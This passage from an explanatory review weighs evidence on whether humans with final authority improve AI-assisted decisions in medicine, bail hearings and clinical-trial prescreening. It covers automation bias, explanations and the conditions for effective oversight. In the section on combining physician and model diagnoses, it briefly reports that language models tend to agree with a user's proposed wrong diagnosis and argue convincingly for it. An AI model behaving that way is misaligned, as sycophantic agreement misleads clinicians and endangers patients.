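|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A rough calculation shows what went wrong with the reviews. Someone who flipped a coin whenever they disagreed with the AI would score halfway between their own accuracy and the AI's, which is 64% for reviews and 77% for birds. Someone who always recognised the right answer when either they or the AI had it would fail only when both were wrong. If human and AI errors were independent, that person would score 1 − (0.27 × 0.45), or 88%, on reviews and 1 − (0.27 × 0.19), or 95%, on birds.

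On fake reviews, participants closed about a fifth of the gap between the coin flip and the perfect chooser, compared with almost three quarters on birds. They could have beaten the AI by a wide margin on the reviews, but they often couldn't tell which of the two answers to believe. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust a machine that does it. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says that a human who is better than the AI is probably also better at knowing which of them to trust.

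If this is right, stronger AI will in one sense make human final authority a greater disadvantage, because more tasks will move into the group where the AI alone outperforms the human alone. In that group, the combinations did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, though they still did better than people working unaided by 0.74.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Many participants were students or paid online workers, and people in real workplaces may know their task and software far better.

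### Whether people can learn when to trust the system

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reviewed the same 74 papers and found that in the typical study, a participant judged 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback on the outcomes.

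Humans and AI together performed slightly better than whichever was better alone when participants received feedback (g = 0.12), and slightly worse when they did not (g = −0.17), though neither figure differs reliably from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

This is a plausible reason for the poor results, since it is hard to learn when to trust an adviser without finding out when the adviser was wrong. But the evidence is weak. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues describe the result as tentative. In three studies with data on each successive case, participants learned to follow the AI when it was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

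People get poor feedback on many real decisions. A radiologist may learn a year later that she missed a tumour, or never learn it if the patient moves away. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't find out whether he would have come back for trial. Someone with decades of experience in such a job may have had less chance to learn than a laboratory participant who saw the right answer after each of 30 cases.

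### Clinicians with and without AI

The pattern is similar in medicine. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. They found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one finished and handed the case to the other.

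Trials with large language models have added to the evidence of this gap. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Graders scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

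The physicians with access to the model therefore gained almost nothing from it, even though it was much better at diagnosis than they were. One explanation was that they didn't know how to use it. Some may have typed in a narrow question, as they would with a search engine, instead of pasting in the whole case.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested a procedure in which the clinician and the model first assessed each case separately. The model then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on both views. Clinicians averaged 85% when they received the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources.

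This is one of the better results for the combination, and the gain over unaided clinicians was large. But the model alone scored 90%, which was not statistically significantly different from the scores of clinicians using it. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the clinicians made the model's answers worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them either.

In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and further tests, where the right answer often depends on weighing risks. Physicians who used GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those who did not, and spent longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so on this task keeping a physician in charge made no measurable difference to quality compared with using the model alone, but it took a physician's time.

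Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review the newer trials in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. They conclude that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, and call the evidence highly uncertain. They also found that the models improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%, so a physician who signs such a document without reading it risks approving errors. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* is more optimistic and cites, for example, a study in which AI drafts made chest X-ray reporting faster and more sensitive without lowering its overall quality. To show complementarity, though, a study also has to test the AI without the radiologist.

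*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' synopsis of an article published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* by August 2026, warns that review by a physician may sometimes lower accuracy. It contrasts this possibility with the position of American medical associations that AI should support physicians' judgement.

Most of these trials used written cases, which probably makes physicians look less useful than they are. In a written case, someone has already examined the patient, noticed what matters and described it clearly. On a ward, the physician has to do that first, and she may notice things that never reach the record. A model that scores 90% on written cases can reason well from a good account of the patient, but it may not be able to do the physician's job.

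### When a formula has the final say

Physicians can also improve a diagnosis without making the final decision. UCSF's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* summarises a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, who statistically combined the diagnoses of physicians and five language models. They used more than 2,000 written cases and 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. Mixed groups of humans and models made the most accurate diagnoses.

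Combining opinions can improve accuracy, even when one member is weaker than the others. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time, two language models are each right 80% of the time, and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, both models are right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8). Exactly one model is right in 32% of cases, and the physician then casts the deciding vote and is right three quarters of the time, which adds 24 percentage points. The group is therefore right 88% of the time, more often than any of its members.

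The gain from combining judgements shrinks if the members tend to make the same mistakes, as two language models trained on similar text probably do. A human tends to make different mistakes, so she adds more than her own accuracy would suggest. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgements has well-documented benefits, whereas the benefits of showing a human the AI's answer and letting her decide are not well documented.

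This is evidence for consulting physicians, but it does not support giving them final authority. The formula overrides the physician whenever the two models outvote her, even if she is sure they have missed something. The arrangement also depends on her forming an opinion before she sees the models' conclusions. A physician can influence a language model too, because language models tend to agree with views the user has already expressed. If she starts by proposing the wrong diagnosis, the model may agree and give convincing reasons for it.

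### Judges who decide on bail

Bail decisions let researchers study what experienced officials do with real cases. An American judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on predicting whether the defendant will return to court and commit no new crimes, and a computer can predict this from past records.

Comparing the judge with the computer is hard because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The judge may also have jailed him for a good reason that isn't in the data. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) relies on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

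In outline, the researchers started with people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour is on record. An algorithm then chose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would have. If the people it left free committed fewer offences than those the stricter judge released, the algorithm had made better choices about whom to jail.

Their simulation suggests that an algorithm could cut crime, which here includes failing to appear in court, by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or jail 42.0% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could also lower the percentage of African Americans and Hispanics in jail at the same time. These gains are large, but the simulation assumes that the algorithm makes the decisions, whereas a judge in a real courtroom could reject its advice.

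Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied an American city where judges received an algorithm's recommendation and often departed from it. For 90% of the judges, the overrides made decisions less accurate than the algorithm's would have been. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than choosing defendants at random.

The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely than the others to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to a striking event. These judges' results are the best evidence in the bail studies for human final authority, because they come from real decisions and show that some people can improve on a good algorithm. They don't justify giving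 every judge the same freedom to override, unless the aim is something other than accuracy.

Judges may also have reasons to follow or reject a recommendation that have little to do with the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the personal risk a judge takes in making a decision. For example, if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she has some protection from blame if she followed the algorithm's advice, but not if she went against it.

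Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to jail a high-risk defendant just before the vote. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and the amount of misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. Stricter accountability made the judges follow the algorithm more often without improving how they used it.

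### A trial of human review at a cancer centre

Few trials have randomly assigned the human check itself. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) reports one that did, with 20,707 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. Each day, an AI processed patients' scan reports to find those whose cancer had grown and who would probably need a new treatment. It then triggered emails to their oncologists about clinical trials that matched the genetics of the tumour.

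A third of the patients were in a control group whose oncologists got no emails. The researchers divided the rest into two nearly equal groups. In one, the emails went out automatically. In the other, a research assistant checked the patient's record first and could stop the email.

The assistant stopped 269 of 1,158 emails, or 23%. In only 46 of these was the AI plainly wrong about the cancer or the need for treatment. More often, the record showed something the AI had not taken into account, such as uncontrolled brain tumours (96 cases) or no measurable tumour (76). Some patients had already started another treatment, and 11 had entered a hospice.

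Nearly a quarter of the emails therefore had a problem that a person could find, usually a relevant fact that the AI had not used. Yet the review had no detectable effect on the outcome. Patients in the two email groups joined clinical trials at similar rates. Among oncologists who answered a survey, 81% in the reviewed group said the patient had just changed treatment or was likely to soon, compared with 84% in the unreviewed group.

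Human review could still be useful elsewhere, because this trial gave it little chance to help. Of the patients whose oncologists could receive the emails, 2.20% joined a trial, compared with 2.03% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Since sending the emails did not clearly raise enrolment, sorting them could hardly have done so. Oncologists could also easily ignore an unsuitable email, and they still made every treatment decision. A similar check on chemotherapy orders might save lives, because a wrong order does far more damage than a wrong email. The trial shows that the number of errors a reviewer catches is a poor measure of how much good the review does.

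Human review with AI can also save time. Qian describes a randomised trial by Guido and colleagues in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for clinical trials much faster than people who read the records by hand, and just as accurately. A hospital short of staff may benefit more from equal accuracy in less time than from a small gain in accuracy.

### Why people accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones

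A person with final authority can err by accepting a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one. People often accept bad recommendations because of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues tested for this bias in a 2023 experiment where 27 radiologists rated mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

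The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82% to about 46%. The radiologists had final authority over every rating and the skill to get most of them right, yet wrong suggestions changed many of their answers. A person's sign-off on a suggestion is therefore weak evidence that they checked the case independently.

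People also reject good advice from a model after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

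This reaction is harmful because every useful system makes visible mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time will be wrong about once in every 20 cases, and a busy physician may see that many in a morning. If she then stops following its advice on cases where it is better than she is, her patients lose the benefit of its correct answers. The same person can trust the system too much until it fails and too little afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research on both excessive and insufficient reliance as possible reasons for their results.

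Irrelevant detail causes further errors of rejection. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' behavior, and concluded that judges respond to "noise" (details that vary from case to case without predicting anything) as if it were a signal. A defendant may seem surly because he hasn't slept, and the judge may take this as a sign that he'll skip his trial. Two of those researchers, Ludwig and Mullainathan, add that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, which is hard to explain if they all respond to what matters.

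A judge who jails a defendant for being surly will feel that she is paying attention to the person in front of her, as a human should. Angelova and colleagues found that some overrides were no better than random, but the judges who made them may have felt as sure of them as of the good ones.

### When overrides improve decisions

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a good override. Suppose a formula predicts, from years of records, that a man will go to the cinema this week. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the accident should ignore its prediction.

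This override is easy to defend because the broken leg is certain, decisive and missing from the formula. A surly expression is also missing from the formula, but it is neither certain nor decisive. Final authority is difficult in large part because a person has to tell these two kinds of information apart, and Angelova and colleagues' study suggests that perhaps one in ten judges can do so reliably.

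Human review may work better in some jobs than in others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers at a child welfare agency who used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they had not been told about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had said, and it didn't match the wrong score.

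The child welfare workers and the research assistant in Boston could both consult evidence that the system's output did not reflect. Participants who judged fake hotel reviews had only the text that the AI had processed, and they were worse than the AI at using it. Whether a human has independent evidence probably matters more than how senior she is or how carefully she thinks about the recommendation.

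A human may also help with unusual cases. A model learns from past cases, so its answers are least reliable when a patient resembles few of them. A physician may have little experience with such patients either, but she can recognise that the case is unusual and order another test or call a colleague. In most experiments, participants can't order tests or consult colleagues and have to pick an answer.

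### What accuracy scores leave out

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that average accuracy treats all errors alike. Suppose that over 1,000 cases an AI alone makes 20 minor errors, each doing one unit of harm, and one disastrous error that does 100. If a human makes the final decision, minor errors double to 40, but she catches half of the disastrous ones. The combination is less accurate, with 40.5 errors on average instead of 21, but it does less harm, with 90 units (40 + 50) instead of 120.

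These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the claim that humans catch half of the disasters. The experiments provide little evidence for or against that claim, since a participant who judges 30 cases has only about a 3% chance of meeting an error that occurs once in 1,000. Automation bias is a reason to doubt it, because someone who has seen a system give 900 good answers in a row may read the next one less carefully. Still, a lower average score doesn't prove that a human-AI combination is more dangerous. A hospital would have to measure serious errors separately, over many more cases than a laboratory study can cover.

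A score also requires a correct answer, and people may disagree about what that is. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may care about racial inequality or about violent crime in particular, not just the overall crime rate. A judge who releases a low-level thief likely to miss a court date and jails a man she thinks will attack his wife may look inaccurate by one measure and sensible by another. In the simulation, crime fell in every category, including violent crime, so the main result stands despite this objection. The objection would be much more serious for a decision like the one about the patient with kidney disease and low blood pressure. If he declines the recommended drug because he is afraid of falling, a study that uses the guideline as its answer key will count his decision as an error.

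Medical studies also often stop measuring too early. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for humans working with AI but usually measured performance on a short task rather than what happened to patients. Researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. A study may therefore show that physicians diagnose more accurately with AI without showing that patients live longer or that a harmed patient can get an explanation.

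Fairness to the individual is the hardest of these to score. Researchers can measure whether one group is jailed more often than another with similar risk, and both the simulated algorithm and the best judges did well on such measures. But they can't measure in the same way what a defendant loses if nobody listens to him. Binns's argument for individual justice is about that loss, so the finding that 90% of judges override badly doesn't refute it. The finding does mean that a court that keeps the judge's final say for the sake of a fair hearing may be jailing people whom the algorithm would have released without any increase in crime.

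## Do explicit rules and proofs help the person who decides?

People with final authority often can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Many supporters of hybrid AI expect explicit rules to help, because people who can read the steps behind a recommendation can look for faulty ones and correct them. This is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it on people at work. In the most direct trial so far, a hybrid system made research staff somewhat more accurate but saved them no time. Experiments with other kinds of explanation suggest that explanations help mainly when they make an answer easy to check, and some of the most important steps in a chain of rules are hard to check.

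### Symbols as a shared language

The best-known version of the argument comes from Kambhampati and colleagues, in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm for Explainable and Advisable AI Systems* (2022). Scaraggi and colleagues describe it as a proposal for a shared vocabulary of explicit concepts that a system would use to explain itself and people would use to advise it. Developers would start with concepts that people already use for the task, connect each one to the representations inside the AI model, and keep adding and adjusting concepts as people gave feedback.

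In a hospital, for example, the vocabulary might include "low blood pressure", which developers would connect to readings in the patient's record. A physician might find that the system has no term for dizziness that occurs only when a patient stands up. Once developers add one, she can use it to correct the system, and the system can use it to explain a recommendation.

Scaraggi and colleagues want to build hybrid AI into human-AI collaboration for similar reasons. They argue that a clinician who works with an opaque model may trust it too much or too little, or may have to work out the reasons for its output herself, which adds to her workload. They illustrate their framework with a semi-autonomous car and a system that ranks security alerts, but neither example is a trial with drivers or analysts.

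The argument assumes that a busy person will read the steps and recognise a faulty one. An example in *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (Saxena and Gaur, 2026) shows why someone can read the steps and still miss the fault. A patient tells a clinician that nothing seems fun any more, that he lies awake at night, and that he keeps remembering his father's violent temper. The system links childhood abuse to a sleep disorder and then to depression, and retrieves documents about care for trauma. The clinician can easily confirm that the patient mentioned his father and his sleepless nights. But the conversation doesn't establish that the abuse caused the insomnia. That link is plausible because it holds for many patients, and the clinician can't tell by rereading it whether it holds for this one.

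### A trial with cancer research staff

To check whether a cancer patient qualifies for a clinical trial, research coordinators first search her records for facts such as the stage of the cancer. This step is called prescreening. Parikh's *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* describes a randomised trial, published in 2026, that compared prescreening by coordinators with and without AI.

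*Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening* (2024), an interim analysis by Parikh, Guido and colleagues, describes the study design in more detail. The system converted scanned documents into text, extracted facts and the relationships between them, and used both deep learning and symbolic AI to draw conclusions. For each patient, the coordinators recorded 13 items, including the type and stage of the cancer, earlier drug treatments, and mutations that a drug could target. Two coordinators processed the records in blocks of 20 and were randomly assigned to see or not see the system's annotations for each block. They entered the final answers themselves in either case. Two or three clinicians, who didn't know whether a coordinator had used the AI, then determined the correct answers.

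Qian describes a trial by Guido and colleagues in which AI made prescreening much faster but no more accurate. That description refers to this interim analysis, so there was only one trial, and its final results were different. The table compares the interim and final analyses. The final number of patients comes from a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah.

| | Interim analysis | Final analysis |
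|---|---|---|
| Patients | 74 | 355 |
| Accuracy, coordinators with AI | 78.7% | 76% |
| Accuracy, coordinators alone | 76.7% | 71% |
| Accuracy, AI alone | 63.5% | Lower than coordinators alone |
| Time per patient with AI | 34.1 minutes | About 37 minutes |
| Time per patient without AI | 43.9 minutes | About 37 minutes |

The time saving of almost ten minutes disappeared, and a small difference in accuracy grew and became statistically significant. Five percentage points on 13 items is about two more correct answers for every three patients.

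The coordinators and the AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' review found that such combinations tended to do this when the human was better than the machine. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* confirms that the AI alone was less accurate than the coordinators in the full trial too.

The benefit varied a lot between items. Coordinators interpreted biomarkers (measurable features of a tumour, such as mutations) correctly 91% of the time with AI and 81% without it. But with AI they recorded performance status, a score for how well a patient can manage everyday activities, less accurately. Parikh reports that coordinators who used the AI did worse than those who did not when it was badly wrong. They also did worse than the AI alone when it was right and they doubted it. The system's annotations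 did not prevent either mistake.

Parikh thinks the coordinators saved no time because they switched from searching for information to checking the AI's work, which may have kept them from relying on it too much. If he is right, checking the AI's answers took about as long as finding them from scratch.

The trial compared a hybrid system with no AI, so it can't show whether the symbolic part helped. An equally accurate, purely neural system might have produced the same gain. To isolate the effect of explicit reasons, researchers would have to give another group of coordinators the same answers without the reasons.

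The trial's design and funding are also reasons for caution. It took place at one cancer centre and used old records, so it didn't measure whether more patients joined clinical trials. Mendel.ai paid for the research and took part in it. Winship Cancer Institute states that the funder had no role in the design or analysis, but *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening*, a disclosure page from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, lists Mendel among the companies in which Parikh has a financial stake.

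Other trials have found that AI saves time, but some of them gave the human a smaller role. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment*, an AI tool called RECTIFIER screened patients first, and staff then briefly reviewed the ones it judged eligible. This process found 458 eligible patients in the time that staff working by hand found 284, and 35 of them joined the trial, compared with 19 of those found by hand. These practical benefits are larger than those measured in Parikh's trial. But staff did not review the patients RECTIFIER rejected, so they could not correct its wrong rejections.

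*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* cites a user study in which another system, TrialGPT, cut screening time by 42.6%, but notes that nobody has yet shown that such savings carry over to routine work. The ten-minute saving that disappeared in Parikh's trial is a good reason to wait for that evidence.

### Asking a person for the missing fact

A system can also use explicit rules to work out what it needs to ask. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity in Phase I Oncology* (Kern, 2026) describes a hybrid system that does this for early-stage cancer trials. A language model extracts seven facts from a patient's case, including age, the type of cancer and four blood test results. A rule engine compares them with the trial's limits, such as creatinine no higher than 1.5, and classifies the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous.

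If a fact is missing or unclear, TrialTriage emails the trial's investigator to ask for it. A language model extracts the fact from the reply, and the rule engine classifies the patient again. If the investigator doesn't reply, the system sends a reminder after 24 hours and refers the case for manual review after 48. A final email asks the investigator to review and approve all the classifications, so the investigator keeps final authority.

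This arrangement gives the human a much smaller job than checking a whole chain of reasoning. A question such as "What was the patient's creatinine?" has a short answer that someone can look up. There is some evidence that such corrections help. Kern cites an earlier study in which human feedback raised a matching system's performance from 88.0% to 92.7%.

There is much less evidence for TrialTriage itself. Kern tested it on 90 invented patient cases written by three language models, and it classified all of them correctly. The models had written the cases to fit the seven criteria, so the perfect score shows that the system can apply its own rules but not, as Kern acknowledges, how it would perform in a hospital. Five human reviewers averaged 96.7% accuracy on 30 of the cases. They needed only about 20 seconds per case because each was two or three sentences long, whereas the coordinators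 in Parikh's trial spent 37 minutes on a real patient's record.

Kern tested the exchange with the investigator on only six ambiguous cases. The replies settled four, and the other two stayed ambiguous because the replies didn't contain the missing information.

The system also sends the investigator a question only when it detects a missing fact. If the language model misreads a creatinine of 1.9 as 1.2, no fact is missing, so the investigator gets no question. The patient appears on the list of eligible patients, and the investigator has to notice the mistake there.

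During testing, Kern found a mistake in the rules. TrialTriage disagreed with the answer key on more than half of the cases written by one of the models, Grok 4. The rule engine accepted only "pancreatic adenocarcinoma", but some cases used "pancreatic cancer". Kern changed the rule to accept both, and the disagreements disappeared.

This supports the claim that people can find and correct a faulty rule. But Kern was the system's developer, and he knew something was wrong because he had an answer key. An investigator with one patient and no answer key would have had less reason to suspect the rule.

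The correction may also have introduced a new error. Most pancreatic cancers are adenocarcinomas, but some are neuroendocrine tumours, which grow differently and need different drugs. If a record describes such a tumour only as "pancreatic cancer", the new rule lets the patient through. This problem did not show up in any of the 90 cases, and although the rule is easy to read, a reader needs to know some oncology to spot it.

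### Explanations that make people agree

Researchers have learned more about how explanations affect decisions from experiments with neural and simulated systems. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw explanations, such as highlighted words in a review. Human experts wrote some of the explanations.

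The AI's advice made people more accurate, but the explanations did not add to the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

An explanation of this kind can look useful in a simple test. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no answer 80% of the time. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 80% and 50%. (These numbers are invented.) When she rejects a wrong answer she ends up with the right one, so her accuracy is

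without explanations: (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.68

with explanations: (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.74

Her accuracy rises by six points only because the system is usually right. She is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and she would have scored 80% by accepting every answer. If the system were right for only 20% of a group of patients, the same explanations would lower her accuracy from 62% to 56%.

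Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how a systematically biased medical AI affects clinicians' diagnoses. Clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays, and were right 73% of the time without help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased predictions lowered their accuracy to 61.7%. When the clinicians also saw explanations, their accuracy was 63.9%, an improvement that could easily have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to protect patients from a flawed AI.

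The explanations in this experiment were heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. One of the biased models diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over, which a heat map cannot show. If the system had printed the rule "if the patient is 80 or over, diagnose pneumonia", clinicians would have rejected it at once.

This is a good reason to think that explicit rules would do better than heat maps, although the experiment didn't test rules. The advantage depends on where the bias is. A hybrid system would probably still use a neural network to process the X-ray. If the network had learned to associate old age with pneumonia, it might wrongly report "signs of pneumonia present" for an older patient, and a sensible rule would then recommend antibiotics. The clinician would see a sensible rule and a false finding, as with the network that learned to report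 pedestrians as red lights.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can stop people from following wrong advice. Their paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The AI suggested an exit, sometimes the wrong one, and in some conditions also highlighted a path through the maze.

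On easy mazes, the highlighted path made little difference, since people could find the way out themselves. On hard mazes, people who saw the path followed fewer wrong suggestions. Solving the maze would have taken them a long time, but they could quickly trace the path and see when it went through a wall. People relied on the AI more when the explanation was harder to use, and less when they could earn more for a correct answer.

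Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this as people weighing the costs and benefits of checking. In a simplified version, let q be the chance that a check reveals an error, L the harm that correcting the error would prevent, and C the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

q × L > C

Suppose 5% of a prescreening system's answers are wrong, and correcting one is worth an hour of a coordinator's time. A check is then worth up to three minutes of her time (0.05 × 60). That is enough to confirm a highlighted sentence, which takes one minute, but not to read the whole record, which takes 37. With a chemotherapy order, correcting an error is worth so much more that reading the whole record may well be worthwhile. However, the clinician has to make time for the check, while the patient bears most of the harm from an error, so a clinician under pressure may check less than her patients would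 want.

In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue more generally from such experiments that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. The path through a maze does this because she can see when the path is wrong. A list of the words that influenced a model doesn't, because the words may have influenced it in the same way whether the answer was right or wrong. They think most explanations don't help people verify answers, and many tasks don't lend themselves to verification.

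A trace is a record of the rules a system applied and the facts it applied them to. As with the maze path, anyone can check that each conclusion follows from the steps before it. But a rule executor already gets those inferences right. To check the facts, the clinician has to go back to the patient's record.

### What a clinician can check in a minute

The steps of a trace can differ widely in what a doctor would have to read to verify them. The table lists the reading for each step in the case of a lung cancer patient for whom MedDEx recommended osimertinib.

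| Step in the trace | What the doctor has to read |
|---|---|
| The tumour measured 1.8 cm | One sentence of the pathology report |
| A tumour of 1.8 cm is T1b | One row of the staging table |
| The tumour has the EGFR L858R mutation | One line of the laboratory report |
| The patient has had curative surgery | The operation note |
| No lymph nodes beyond the hilar group contain cancer | Every scan and pathology report that covers the chest |
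| The cancer has not spread to distant organs | Every scan, and any notes about new symptoms |
| The patient belongs in the branch for treatment after surgery | The conditions for that branch and the earlier ones |
| Osimertinib is suitable for this patient | His other drugs and illnesses, including any the rules don't mention |

She could verify any of the first four steps in less than a minute if the trace linked each one to its source. She can also check the choice of branch quickly once she accepts the facts.

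The steps about lymph nodes and distant spread are different because they are claims that something is absent. One sentence can establish that a patient has a mutation, but the record may have no single sentence that establishes that the cancer has not spread. Even a scan report of "no distant disease" settles the matter only if no later scan found some. If the language model missed last week's scan, the trace would still show no distant spread, and the doctor would have no highlighted sentence to question. She would have to know about the scan already or look for it herself.

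Osimertinib can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a doctor should consider whether the patient has a heart condition before prescribing it. If the rules don't cover this, the trace will have no step about it, and the doctor can verify every step without thinking about the patient's heart.

Error figures for one hybrid system suggest how often a trace would reveal a mistake. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* breaks down the errors of a neurosymbolic program that matches cancer patients to trials. Ambiguous or negated language caused 18% of them, faults in converting scanned pages to text 12%, and mismatched medical terms 10%. Together these make up 40% of the errors, and a reviewer could often detect them by comparing the extracted fact with the original sentence.

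Missing structured data contributed another 28%. The record often implied that a patient met a requirement without stating it, so the program wrongly rejected the patient. A link to the source is much less help here, because the program never identified a source. The reviewer would have to read the record and draw the inference herself, and would do so only if someone asked her to look at rejected patients.

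Proofs have a similar imbalance. When Xie and Du's solver reports that two guidelines conflict, it can supply an example of a patient whom both cover. A physician doesn't have to know how the solver works to read both recommendations and confirm that they give this patient opposite instructions. If the conflict comes from a bad translation, she may well notice.

The solver's report of no conflict is a claim that no possible patient could receive opposite instructions. A clinician can't confirm that by considering patients one at a time. Some solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check, which is good protection against a fault in the solver. But the proof may have thousands of steps, and it can't reveal a rule that was left out when the guidelines were translated into formulas. To be sure, the clinician would have to compare every formula with the guidelines, which would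 take a team weeks and can't be done while a patient is waiting.

Explicit rules may therefore help people who review a system more than those who use it on each case. A hospital committee can spend an hour on TrialTriage's rule about pancreatic cancer, ask an oncologist about neuroendocrine tumours, and correct the rule for every later patient. An investigator who receives a list of eligible patients has little reason to read the rule.

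## What does a human need for the final say to be real?

A person can have final authority and still have little chance of stopping a bad decision. Suppose a hybrid system drafts drug orders, and no order reaches a patient until a physician approves it. She has the final say, but she has to review 960 orders in an eight-hour day, which leaves 30 seconds for each, and to reject one she has to fill in a form that takes four minutes.

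### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account, someone oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it
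- self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out
- fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

The physician has causal power, because an order she rejects never reaches the patient. Sterz and colleagues contrast real power with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. They would count rejecting an order as a real option even though each rejection puts her eight orders behind, because an option can be unattractive and still be real.

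She falls furthest short on epistemic access. In 30 seconds she can compare a dose with one laboratory result, but the research coordinators in Parikh's trial needed about 37 minutes to go through a patient's record. If the system missed an allergy on page 40, she won't find it. Thirty seconds could be enough if she could see the danger. Sterz and colleagues accept that a factory worker who hits the stop button in a split second can be effective, because he can see that the robot is about to injure someone.

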